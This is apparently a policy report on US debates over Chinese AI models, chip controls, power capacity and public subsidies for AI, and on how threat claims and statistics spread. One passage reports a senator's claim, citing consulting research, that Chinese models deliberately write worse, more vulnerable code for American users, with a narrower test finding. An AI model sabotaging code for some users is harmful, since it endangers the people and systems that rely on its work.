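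On 29 July Senator Tom Cotton (2026) sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a plan for strict controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models, and support for American open-weight models. It did not include a general ban on Chinese models. Cotton thought customers were choosing Chinese models because they were cheap and "good enough", and would prefer American ones if they had the option. He proposed no budget for creating those American models. Lutnick could not have imposed the contractor ban himself, because other agencies write the government's purchasing rules.

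Cotton was most worried about code. He wrote that large defence contractors use Cursor to build software for the Pentagon, and that Chinese models write worse and more vulnerable code when the user is American. He cited research by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton for the second claim. CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 found a narrower effect, linked to subjects such as Tibet and Falun Gong. But the Pentagon has reason to be careful about which models write its software even without proof of sabotage, and it can afford the American alternatives.

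The cost of a contractor ban would depend on whether it covered only work for the government, which Cotton did not specify. If it did, Microsoft could keep Chinese models out of its federal products and use them elsewhere. A 2018 law on Huawei equipment was stricter. It stopped agencies from contracting with companies that use the equipment as an important part of any system, even if the contract has nothing to do with that system. A ban like that would create an immediate problem for SpaceX, which sells launches to the Pentagon and has bought Anysphere.

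Members of Congress have since proposed several narrower versions.

| Proposal | Models covered | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | Models associated with ten named Chinese developers, and models derived from them | The Pentagon |
| China FIREWALL Act, introduced 1 October 2026 | Models from "foreign entities of concern", and software built on them | Federal agencies |
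| House chairmen's report, 20 November 2026 | Models developed in China | Companies doing federal contract work or running sensitive parts of critical infrastructure |

The FIREWALL Act would give the White House budget office 60 days to write the rules, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Agencies would also have to remove Chinese models they already use. Reuters reported in September that a government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

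None of these proposals would stop an ordinary startup from using Kimi K3. But a startup that hopes to sell to an agency, or to a company that supplies one, might choose an American model now to avoid rebuilding its product later.

### Decisions since October

The House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, made 12 recommendations in November. These included an American open-weight initiative and an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models in a product for buyers (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen accepted that American developers had yet to match the combination of price, performance and flexibility that attracts businesses to Chinese models. This weakens the case for a general ban, because companies would lose those models before they had an equivalent.

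Officials at the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed an even milder measure, which would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage companies from relying on the models without imposing new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Reuters also reported that officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. That is true of their response to distillation and the spread of Chinese models, but Z.ai's earlier listing remained in force.

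Customers would learn little about their risk from a notice on a website. Airbnb said it used only a limited number of Chinese models and ran them through American providers that keep its data separate. Thomson Reuters said it runs a heavily retrained version of Qwen on its own systems. Unless the rule required more detail, both would have to post the same notice as a company that sends its customers' messages to a server in China. Some companies would also need to find out which models their suppliers use before they could post an accurate notice.

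Beijing may restrict the models before Washington does. Uren and the House chairmen mentioned reports that the Chinese government was considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. Uren thought Beijing would become uneasy about companies giving away powerful hacking tools. Americans could keep the weights they had already downloaded, but they would have to get newer models elsewhere.

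### Why Washington restricted chips and not models

Days before Reuters reported the disclosure idea, BIS issued its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moolenaar welcomed both, but in very different terms. He said in the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's best chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". He called disclosure of Chinese models "an important step in managing the potential risks". By December, Congress was also about to pass the three chip bills.

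Part of the explanation is that open-weight models are harder to restrict than chips. Advanced chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, and the US already had laws to control their export. Anyone can copy an open-weight model's files, and no existing rule clearly prevents an American from downloading them.

Chip restrictions also had more political support than a ban on Chinese models. Anthropic and several conservative groups openly supported the chip bills, and Nvidia, the company with the most to lose from them, by then expected no revenue from China. No leading AI company publicly asked for a ban on Chinese models, and even Anthropic, the most likely to want one, opposed it. A ban would have hurt American companies in almost every industry. The White House wanted calm relations with Beijing, which made both kinds of restriction less likely, but Congress was prepared to restrict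 chips anyway.

Chip policy may still reduce the supply of Chinese models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described Chinese developers as under pressure from the new chip rule and from American companies' defences against distillation. If they release weaker models in 2027, startups will have fewer good ones to choose from, even without a ban. The startups' July letters were about access to models, which was under more immediate threat.

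Chip controls affect a startup slowly and might even make the computing power it rents cheaper. A ban on Chinese models would raise its costs the following month, perhaps by tens of thousands of dollars. Airbnb, which says it runs overwhelmingly on American models, could absorb that increase, but a company with ten employees and a year's funding might have to lay someone off or raise its prices.

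Academic researchers have a similar problem. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can study and modify open-weight models in ways that closed ones don't allow. American open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection's Beam would still be available, but researchers can't check Chinese models for hidden flaws without access to them.

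## How the China argument is used to ask for public money

AI companies that disagree about chip sales and Chinese models make a similar argument when they want help from Washington. They say China is ahead in something, so the government should help Americans catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic have pointed to China's power plants, while supporters of American open-weight models have pointed to how many people use Chinese models.

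### The electricity comparison

On 27 October 2025 Lehane (2025), by then OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the White House science office that China had added 429 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity in 2024 and the US only 51. A gigawatt is roughly enough for a small American city, according to OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025). That paper, published the month before Lehane's letter, called the difference an "electron gap". Lehane wanted a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year.

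Official figures support the comparison. Renewables Now reported that the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) counted 48.6 GW of new American generating capacity in 2024, slightly less than OpenAI's figure. The gap grew in 2025, based on Chinese government data in The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026) and US figures in EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

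| Year | China added | US added | China's additions as a multiple of America's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 429 GW (OpenAI's figure) | 48.6 GW | 8.8 |
| 2025 | 543 GW | 53 GW | 10.2 |

Lehane seems to have misstated America's share of the world's new electricity capacity. He wrote that China accounted for more than half of the world's electricity growth and that the US "contributed just 51 GW, or 12%". If 51 GW were 12% of the world total, the whole world would have added 425 GW, but China alone added 429 GW. Because 51 is also about 12% of 429, he may have calculated the US figure as a percentage of China's instead of the world's.

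Capacity also overstates how much electricity China gained. Wind and solar made up 47.3% of Chinese capacity at the end of 2025 but produced only 22% of the year's electricity, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). By these figures, a gigawatt of wind or solar produced about a third as much as a gigawatt of anything else, so China's 543 GW were equivalent to roughly 245 GW of other plants. The true figure is somewhat higher, because panels installed in December had produced almost nothing by the end of the year.

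This correction doesn't close the gap, because the US also built mostly solar. Its 53 GW of new capacity included 27.2 GW of solar and 15 GW of batteries, which only store electricity. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that adding capacity is not enough because data centres need power that is available on demand. That is a reason to choose power sources carefully, but it doesn't reduce China's lead.

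### Whether a lead in electricity is a lead in AI

Chinese AI developers are short of chips, so extra electricity does little for them now. If the estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China are about a third of its AI compute, China has the equivalent of around two million H100s. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would need less than 3 GW. Even if Chinese chips used three times as much power for the same work, the power needed would be under 2% of the generating capacity China added in 2025. Cheap, plentiful power could become an advantage in the 2030s if China learns to make many more chips.

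American developers have the opposite problem. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025) estimated that by 2028 AI in the US would need at least 50 GW of power, and training one frontier model would take a 5 GW data centre. New power plants typically waited four to six years for a grid connection. These delays would hold American companies back even if China had no AI industry. Comparing the US with China makes the problem sound more urgent, but it can't show how much power the US needs.

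Lehane wrote that 100 GW a year would cover AI, ordinary demand and the replacement of old plants, but he did not show the calculation. American developers planned to add 86 GW in 2026 without any such target. They will probably build less, since in 2025 they completed 53 of the 63 GW the EIA expected. If they finish the same share in 2026, they will add about 72 GW, a record but well short of the 100 GW OpenAI wanted.

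### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

OpenAI's most valuable request was for a tax credit. The government refunds 35% of what companies invest in factories that make chips or chipmaking equipment (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Lehane asked the White House to work with Congress to extend the credit to AI data centres, AI servers and grid parts such as transformers. He gave no total cost, but OpenAI and its partners planned to invest over $400 billion in their Stargate data centres within three years. If all of that qualified, the credit would be worth $140 billion. This is an upper limit, because Congress might exclude the chips inside the buildings. Much of the money would also go to partners that own the sites.

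Stargate may not have needed the credit. Lehane himself wrote in his letter that OpenAI was on course to secure its full $500 billion commitment ahead of schedule. A subsidy for a data centre that companies would have built anyway mostly raises their profits. The government might get more for its money by supporting projects that have failed to find investors.

The China argument fits another of OpenAI's requests better. Lehane wanted grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, and a national reserve of copper, aluminium, rare earths and raw materials for chips. A few foreign suppliers dominate many of these markets, and he accused China of distorting some of them. A reserve would protect the US if China cut off supplies, unlike a tax credit for data centres, which could increase imports until American factories caught up.

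He also proposed a "Classified Stargate", a set of secure data centres for government AI that private investors would help finance. OpenAI would be an obvious candidate to supply it.

Anthropic asked mainly for faster permits, federal land and new transmission lines. It blamed most of the American delay on regulation, noting that construction permits in China typically take three to six months, while American environmental reviews can take years. It did not want the US to copy China, where many officials avoid environmental reviews or don't enforce the rules. It suggested that, as a last resort, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law meant for national defence, to make utilities connect the largest training centres.

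Anthropic wanted the Energy Department to lend more from two existing credit lines, of $3.25 billion and $2.5 billion, for companies that build transmission lines. The department would then try to sell the loans to investors so that it could lend again. These were the only sums in Anthropic's financial requests. The company also proposed loan guarantees for makers of transformers and circuit breakers, and a promise that the government would buy grid equipment if prices fell below a set level.

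Those guarantees would move some of the AI industry's risk to taxpayers. Anthropic said manufacturers were reluctant to expand because AI's demand for power "might flag". If demand did fall, some manufacturers might default, and the government would have to repay loans for factories built largely to serve AI companies. OpenAI asked for similar guarantees. A transformer factory would still be useful without AI, because the US already had long waits for transformers and also needs them for homes, factories and storm repairs.

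### The argument over loan guarantees

In early November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could also guarantee loans for the company's own expansion. AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) quotes her as saying that a federal "backstop" would "really drop the cost of the financing". Lenders were wary because nobody knew how long an AI data centre would stay useful.

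Under a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the lenders if the borrower can't. If the guarantee lowers the interest rate on a $10 billion loan from 8% to 5%, the borrower saves $300 million a year. Taxpayers lose nothing unless the borrower defaults, but then they could owe most of the $10 billion. A 35% tax credit on a $10 billion project would cost taxpayers $3.5 billion even if the project succeeded.

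Friar withdrew the idea after strong criticism. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did "not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers" (Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025)). David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, promised "no federal bailout for AI" (Tom's Hardware (2025)). Other officials said the government was not considering a backstop (Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025)).

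Altman's denial is consistent with Lehane's letter, which sought guarantees for manufacturers. But Lehane had also asked for a tax credit for data centres, and Altman's rejection of guarantees did not rule out the credit. The credit could cost taxpayers more than the guarantees would.

Friar changed her justification as well as her proposal. At first she talked about the cost of borrowing. In her correction she wrote that "American strength in technology will come from building real industrial capacity", and that government had to play its part. Wheeler (2025) quoted both versions in *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* and asked what the public should expect in return.

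Senator Elizabeth Warren sent a letter demanding details of any plans for taxpayer support (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). In January 2026 she called tax credits and loan guarantees "important tools" for critical industries, but objected to taxpayers carrying the risks while executives and investors took the profits (Senator Warren's office, 2026). The government could meet her objection by charging a fee for guarantees or taking shares in the companies it helps. In his letter, Lehane offered job training and help with the power supply, but no share of the profits.

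Despite Sacks's promise, the government was already prepared to help finance AI infrastructure. In July 2025 Trump had ordered the Commerce Department to start a programme of financial support for large data centre projects and their suppliers. The support could include loans, guarantees, grants and tax incentives. In November the Energy Department lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a Pennsylvania reactor whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy.

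### What Congress passed

OpenAI and Anthropic got much of what they wanted on permits. On 3 December 2026, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (Geman, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, 2026). The law speeds up permits for power plants, pipelines and transmission lines, narrows environmental reviews and limits lawsuits (Blum, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, 2026). Most House Democrats voted against it, and their leaders said it "guts" the main environmental review law (CBS News, *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*, 2026).

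Congress, by contrast, asked data centres to pay more. Under the BAAJA bill, they could contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under the previous policy, according to the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who co-wrote the bill (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). Voters had become angry about electricity bills and data centres. The House had already passed a separate bill in September to make data centres pay for their energy needs (ABC News, *House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers*, 2026), and in October a bipartisan group of House members was questioning Meta's data centre credits (Wu, *Meta data center credits draw congressional scrutiny*, 2026).

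Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, and to cover increases in consumers' bills. The promise applies directly to data centres the company develops with partners. For capacity it leases in existing data centres, Anthropic says only that it is exploring what to do.

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) still see the law as a bailout. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, they concede that it does not explicitly charge taxpayers to rescue AI companies, but they call it a "covert" bailout because looser rules can also prop up an industry. The term is a poor fit for a law that also speeds up solar farms and raises data centres' costs. They make a stronger complaint about financial regulation, writing that the Securities and Exchange Commission exempted some data centre debt from important rules, which makes risky loans easier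 to sell on. If AI companies fail, that could spread the losses to investors who never meant to put money into them.

*President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026), the White House's announcement of the law, began with "faster permits, lower costs and more American jobs" and did not feature the China argument prominently.

### Compute for American open-weight models

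Microsoft, Nvidia and the other signatories of the July 2026 letter asked policymakers to expand access to compute for startups and researchers, and called for investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. They didn't specify an amount or an agency. The letter doesn't mention China, but it appeared a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, as Shepard noted.

The programme's effect would depend heavily on how the government shared out the compute. If it split $100 million among 200 startups, each would get $500,000, enough to rent about 28 chips for a year at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. A startup could adapt a model with that, but it would need far more to train a rival to Kimi K3. Many would probably spend the money on running or adapting Chinese models, so the programme could help American startups but also make them more dependent on China.

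OpenAI made a similar request in another submission to the White House, using the same 429 GW figure to argue that American universities, national laboratories and startups need more compute. But a shortage of computers at an American university is a problem regardless of how many power plants China builds. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research, has run a pilot since 2024 that gives researchers computing time, partly donated by companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia.

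The ATOM Project, a campaign for "American Truly Open Models", had a more specific plan: it wanted several American laboratories, each with at least 10,000 leading chips, to train open models. Nathan Lambert, who also doubted that distillation explains most of China's progress, launched the project in August 2025. In *Towards American Truly Open Models*, published on Interconnects, he warned that the US was losing relevance in open models to China, and described the project as a community movement rather than a fundraiser. The project said China had at least five developers whose open models matched or beat the best American one.

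Lambert estimated that access to 10,000 chips would cost at least $100 million, according to Slashdot. At $2 per chip per hour, that would pay for about seven months. A full year would cost $175 million, so five such laboratories would need nearly $900 million a year for chips alone. The plan addresses the gap he described, because a laboratory with that many chips could train a large model in a few months. Lambert had an interest in the outcome, since he worked at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that develops open models.

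That same month, NSF awarded $75 million of public money to a project led by Ai2 to build open models for scientists, and Nvidia contributed $77 million. NSF's money came from a programme for research infrastructure, while Nvidia's share consisted of technology, resources and expertise, according to CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models*. Ai2 has since begun bringing the project's Nvidia systems into operation. Even if Ai2 could spend the whole $152 million on renting chips, it could rent 10,000 for only about ten months.

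This grant is easy to justify without the China argument. Ai2 publishes its training data and methods as well as its weights, so scientists can study how a model came to behave as it does. Companies have little reason to publish their data and methods, because competitors could use them. The grant is less suited to winning back startups that use Kimi or Qwen, since it is meant to help scientists.

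NSF could afford a larger programme only if Congress kept funding it. The administration wanted to cut the agency's budget for 2026 by more than half, to $3.9 billion, but Congress gave it about $8.75 billion. A cut of that size is hard to reconcile with the view that the US must outspend China on research.

### Investors who pay for an answer to DeepSeek

Private investors have put far more money into American open-weight models than NSF has. In October 2025 Reflection, presenting itself as an American answer to DeepSeek, announced that it had raised $2 billion from investors including Nvidia. That is almost 27 times NSF's share of the Ai2 project. If Reflection fails, the loss will fall on its investors rather than on taxpayers. Amazon and Nvidia also release open-weight models and can pay for them with money from their other businesses.

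Companies may stop releasing their best weights if they can't make money from them, which would strengthen the case for public support. The government could also help by buying more from American developers. Senator Cotton's proposal to ban contractors from using Chinese models would help those developers without a grant, though the contractors would probably pass the cost on to the government.

| Request or project | Sum | Mechanism | Recipient | Outcome |
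|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's wider chip credit | No total; at most $140 billion for Stargate's three-year plan | 35% tax credit | Owners of data centres and factories | Accounts of the December law mention no such credit |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's help for suppliers | No total | Grants, loans, guarantees and purchases | Makers of grid parts and materials | The July 2025 order allows similar support |
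| Anthropic's transmission loans | $5.75 billion in existing credit lines | Federal loans | Companies building power lines | Needed no new law |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's faster permits | None | Change in the law | Energy and data centre developers | Enacted in December 2026 |
| Friar's backstop | No total | Loan guarantee | OpenAI and its lenders | Withdrawn |
| The open-weights letter | No total | Access to compute and shared training resources | Startups and researchers | NSF's earlier pilot covers part of it |
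| The ATOM Project | At least $100 million per 10,000 chips | No funder specified | Several American laboratories | Supporters have endorsed the plan |
| Ai2's science models | $152 million | NSF grant and Nvidia's contribution | Ai2 and its partners | Computing systems coming into use |
| Reflection | $2 billion | Private investment | Reflection | Raised in October 2025 |

Nvidia would benefit from most of these measures without receiving a grant, because data centres, researchers and open-weight developers all buy or rent its chips. If the government pays for shared compute, it could ask AMD, Google and other chip suppliers to bid against Nvidia and so get more computing power for the same money.

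## Why the threat is disputed and not agreed

Companies that want chip controls, a ban on Chinese models in government work or help with power supplies have to persuade officials that China's progress in AI is dangerous enough to justify these measures. International relations scholars have a theory of how this kind of persuasion succeeds, and it helps explain why some warnings about Chinese AI are close to changing the law while others have achieved little.

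### How an issue becomes a security threat

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes a process called securitisation, in which a speaker presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a state or a way of life. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can obtain measures that people would not normally tolerate, such as secrecy, conscription or emergency powers. If the audience rejects it, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move".

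The theory covers only how people come to treat something as a threat, not whether the threat is real. Buzan and his colleagues generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, where opponents can object and officials have to justify the costs. Critics such as Thierry Balzacq later complained that the book was vague about who the audience is. That matters less here, because the audience includes the members of Congress who vote and the officials who sign rules.

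| Speaker | What the speaker says is at risk | Who had to agree | Measure sought | Result by 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Democracies' military security | Congress and the president | Tighter chip controls | Three bills in the final defence bill, awaiting votes |
| Officials wary of Chinese models | National security and supply chains | The rest of the administration | Limits on Chinese open-weight models | No general restriction |
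| Cotton | The safety of government software | Commerce and other agencies | A ban on contractors' use | Not adopted; a Senate provision covers the Pentagon |
| Lehane | America's lead over China | Congress and the White House | Faster permits and a tax credit | Permits law passed without the credit |

Some of these warnings failed before the public heard much about them. In the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-source models. Officials who feared the rules would harm innovation blocked them, according to an Axios report cited by Zhang (2026) in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, an article in the state-run Global Times. In July 2026, a source told Axios that the pressure had become "slower and more durable" and now came through purchasing rules, threats of blacklisting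 and public campaigns.

Even the successful warnings don't fit the theory perfectly. The chip bills spent months in committees while Nvidia lobbied against them, so Congress treated chip exports as an important political issue and not as an emergency. The June order against Fable and Mythos was much closer to an exceptional measure, since Anthropic had to shut down both products within hours. But the government used it against an American company, not a Chinese one, over a security flaw.

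Opponents of the restrictions also talk about security. They mostly argue that the restrictions would make the threat from China worse, perhaps because that is an easier case to make in Washington than arguing that China is not much of a threat. Huang warns that export controls could hand leadership in AI infrastructure to China, and the startups say that losing Chinese models would weaken American technology.

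### Whether the US and China are in a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing. Such talk makes governments suspicious of each other and makes cooperation look naive. If countries do start to race, developers may neglect safety, and a country that expects to lose may attack before its rival wins. Victory could also be dangerous because it might give one government or company far too much power.

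In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was trying to reach superintelligence first. China's spending gives his argument some support. Four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion, according to estimates cited in *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Another estimate put Chinese spending as high as $98 billion, which is still much less than the four American companies invested.

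But China may be spending less because it can't buy enough chips. Luong calls it an open question whether China chose its strategy or adapted to necessity. Chinese companies may also have different aims from their government. DeepSeek's founder has said his company's goal is artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking.

People who believe in the race think a small lead could be decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI systems would soon speed up AI research so much that a lead of a few months could bring overwhelming military power. In November 2024 the commission that later published Luong's paper recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence.

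People can believe that the US and China are in an AI race without wanting the US to move as fast as possible. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accepted that the rivalry was real but opposed an open attempt to win it. They expected a rival to sabotage any country that seemed about to win, so such an attempt could start the conflict it was supposed to prevent.

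Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that being first matters so much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argued that countries gain power from technologies such as electricity and computing by spreading them through the whole economy. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but Ding argues that the US became the leading economy because it trained enough engineers to bring machine-made, interchangeable parts into many industries. On this view, the US could have the best model and still fall behind if its factories and hospitals used AI badly.

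Several writers have applied this kind of argument to China. *Open models and practical propagation* (Borràs, 2025) describes a Chinese strategy of releasing open models and practical applications for quick economic gains and influence abroad. Luong thinks Chinese factories will use small models, collect data from them and use it to build better models. Chip controls would do little to stop this, because small models don't need the most advanced chips.

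Luong's evidence that this is happening is weaker than her theory. One of her examples is a factory in Guangdong where AI helped cut equipment repairs by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. That is a modest sum, and her source for it is Huawei. She also quotes a co-founder of Z.ai who called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". Ding wrote in a 2022 working paper that China was worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, so his theory doesn't necessarily favour China.

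Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* suggests that the contest is now between open innovation and closed control as well as between America and China. That describes the companies' disagreement well, since Nvidia in America and Moonshot in China both gain when open-weight models spread. It is less useful to an official worried about China's army, which can use a closed model.

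Like Huang and Amodei, Ding and Aschenbrenner disagree partly because they make different forecasts. If AI can soon automate most AI research, historical comparisons with electricity may be a poor guide.

### How one investor's guess became a national statistic

In a July letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton put the share of American startups that build on Chinese models at nearly 80%. He attributed the estimate to a report, which his footnote identifies as Luong's paper. Luong did not measure the share herself, but wrote that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz had given "a rough estimate" of 80%. She cited an August 2025 article in The Economist.

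The partner, Martin Casado, was talking only about startups that pitched to his investment firm and used open-source models, according to CIW's *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*. He later explained that only 20 to 30% of new applicants were in that group. Eighty per cent of that is 16 to 24%, so by his estimate, about a fifth of the startups that approached his firm used Chinese models.

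| Source | Whom the 80% describes | How firm it sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Casado, August 2025 | Startups pitching to his firm that use open-source models | An investor's impression |
| Luong, March 2026 | US startups | One partner's "rough estimate" |
| Cotton, July 2026 | US startups | A report's estimate of "nearly 80%" |

Luong made the more serious mistake when she left out the condition about open-source models. Cotton then left out that the number was one investor's rough estimate, and his "nearly" made it sound like a measurement. News agencies repeated the claim, including IANS in *US senator warns on Chinese AI models* (2026). Luong's paper has a disclaimer that the commission does not necessarily endorse its conclusions. There is no sign that anyone meant to mislead, and the number is used to argue for restrictions even though it came from Casado, whose firm opposes them.

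Measurements of the AI that companies use and buy vary widely. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* draws on spending by businesses that use Ramp's payment cards and software. In June 2026, 5.8% of those that paid for AI used platforms offering open-source and Chinese models. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) put the July figure at 6.1%.

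The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures published a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers in November. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports that open models' share of the tokens American companies used had risen from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending on models had fallen from 6% to 4%. Chinese models accounted for 89% of spending on open models, or about 3.6% of all spending on models. Open models' share of spending is smaller than their share of tokens because they cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed models.

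By contrast, Chinese models handled 116 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens processed on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the week of 2 to 8 November, or 55%, according to 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026). The article warns readers not to confuse usage with revenue.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Casado, as corrected | Startups pitching to one firm, 2025 | 16 to 24% use Chinese models |
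| Ramp | Ramp's customers that pay for AI, June 2026 | 5.8% use platforms with open or Chinese models |
| Menlo Ventures | American companies, September 2026 | About 3.6% of model spending goes to Chinese open models |
| OpenRouter | OpenRouter's customers worldwide, November 2026 | 55% of tokens |

None of these figures measures how many American startups build on Chinese models. Most of the businesses Ramp covers are not technology startups, and it misses companies that download a model and run it on their own machines. It also counts companies that use the platforms only for American open models. Menlo's spending share understates how much customers use cheap models. Menlo has also invested in Anthropic (Menlo Ventures, *2026*, 2026), so it has reason to welcome evidence that customers still pay for closed models. OpenRouter attracts customers who compare prices, and automated agents generate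 80% of its tokens.

A better survey might well find that more startups use Chinese models than Casado thought in 2025. Around the time he spoke, Menlo Ventures (2025) found that only 13% of companies' AI workloads used open-source models from any country, but Chinese models have improved a lot since then. In June 2026 Lindy, a San Francisco startup with 25 employees, was spending more on AI than on salaries. It switched its default model from Claude to DeepSeek V4, and says the switch cut the cost of running its models by about 95%.

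A company can use Chinese models without depending on them. Of the Ramp customers on those platforms, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. A startup that sends its routine work to DeepSeek and its hard problems to Claude would count as building on a Chinese model, but it could probably move the routine work to Claude within days if it could afford the bill.

Writers have exaggerated other figures in similar ways. The American Truly Open Models project found that Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 69% of newly adapted open models in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. The summary of 虎嗅网's *从1%到69%，美国AI对中国开源模型的依赖有多深？* (2026) presented this as the Chinese share of American adaptations, though the article itself doesn't limit the figure to American adaptations. *How China Is Winning the Global AI Race* (2026) called Kimi K2.6 the most widely used AI in the world based on its ranking on OpenRouter.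 These exaggerations help both Americans who want restrictions and Chinese writers who want to celebrate, so neither group has much reason to check them.

### The missile gap

Americans have overestimated a rival's technology before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, politicians and journalists warned that the US was falling behind in long-range missiles. American intelligence agencies estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in the 1960 presidential election.

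New spy satellites then photographed Soviet territory, and by September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now think the Soviet Union had about four, at a time when the US had dozens. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, had produced the highest estimates. Kennedy's government kept building anyway, and the US eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

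The comparison supports some suspicion of warnings from people who sell the remedy, but it doesn't show that the warnings about Chinese AI are wrong. Nobody outside the Soviet Union could inspect its missiles in 1958, but anyone with enough computers can test Kimi K3. The fear in the 1950s was of a Soviet lead that didn't exist, while Amodei and Cotton accept that American models are ahead, and testers have found that Chinese models are months behind.

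Commercial interests were also more one-sided in the 1950s. Missile manufacturers profited from the alarm, and no American company as large as Nvidia had a similar reason to calm it. Today officials can hear from rich companies on both sides, though neither is necessarily telling the truth.

A warning can be wrong when it is made and still come true later, as when the Soviet Union overtook the US in the number of intercontinental missiles around 1970. The closest parallel to the missile gap today is Amodei's fear of a secret model trained for China's army. Outsiders can't test that claim either, because satellite photographs of data centres don't show what runs inside them.

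### The intelligence agencies and the public

American intelligence agencies, which don't sell models or chips, have also warned about Chinese AI. In their 2025 threat assessment, they judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the US as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. Beijing had published a similar goal in 2017, to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The agencies' judgement and the passage Amodei quoted from their 2026 assessment both support the claim that China is a serious competitor, but neither goes as far as his warning of permanent military superiority.

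Intelligence agencies have their own biases, as the missile gap showed, and looking for threats is part of their job. Their public assessments also leave out classified evidence, so they may have better grounds for concern than they can publish.

Opinion polls measure views on AI in general better than views on Chinese models. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The survey came more than a year before Kimi K3, and people may answer differently if asked about a specific Chinese threat. Still, the results suggest that politicians can't assume voters would give up safety rules to win an AI race.

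### How China answers

Chinese officials rarely discuss the American warnings in detail. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that leading developers must slow the pace of AI capability gains. He also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" and supported continued chip controls. Two days later the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance.

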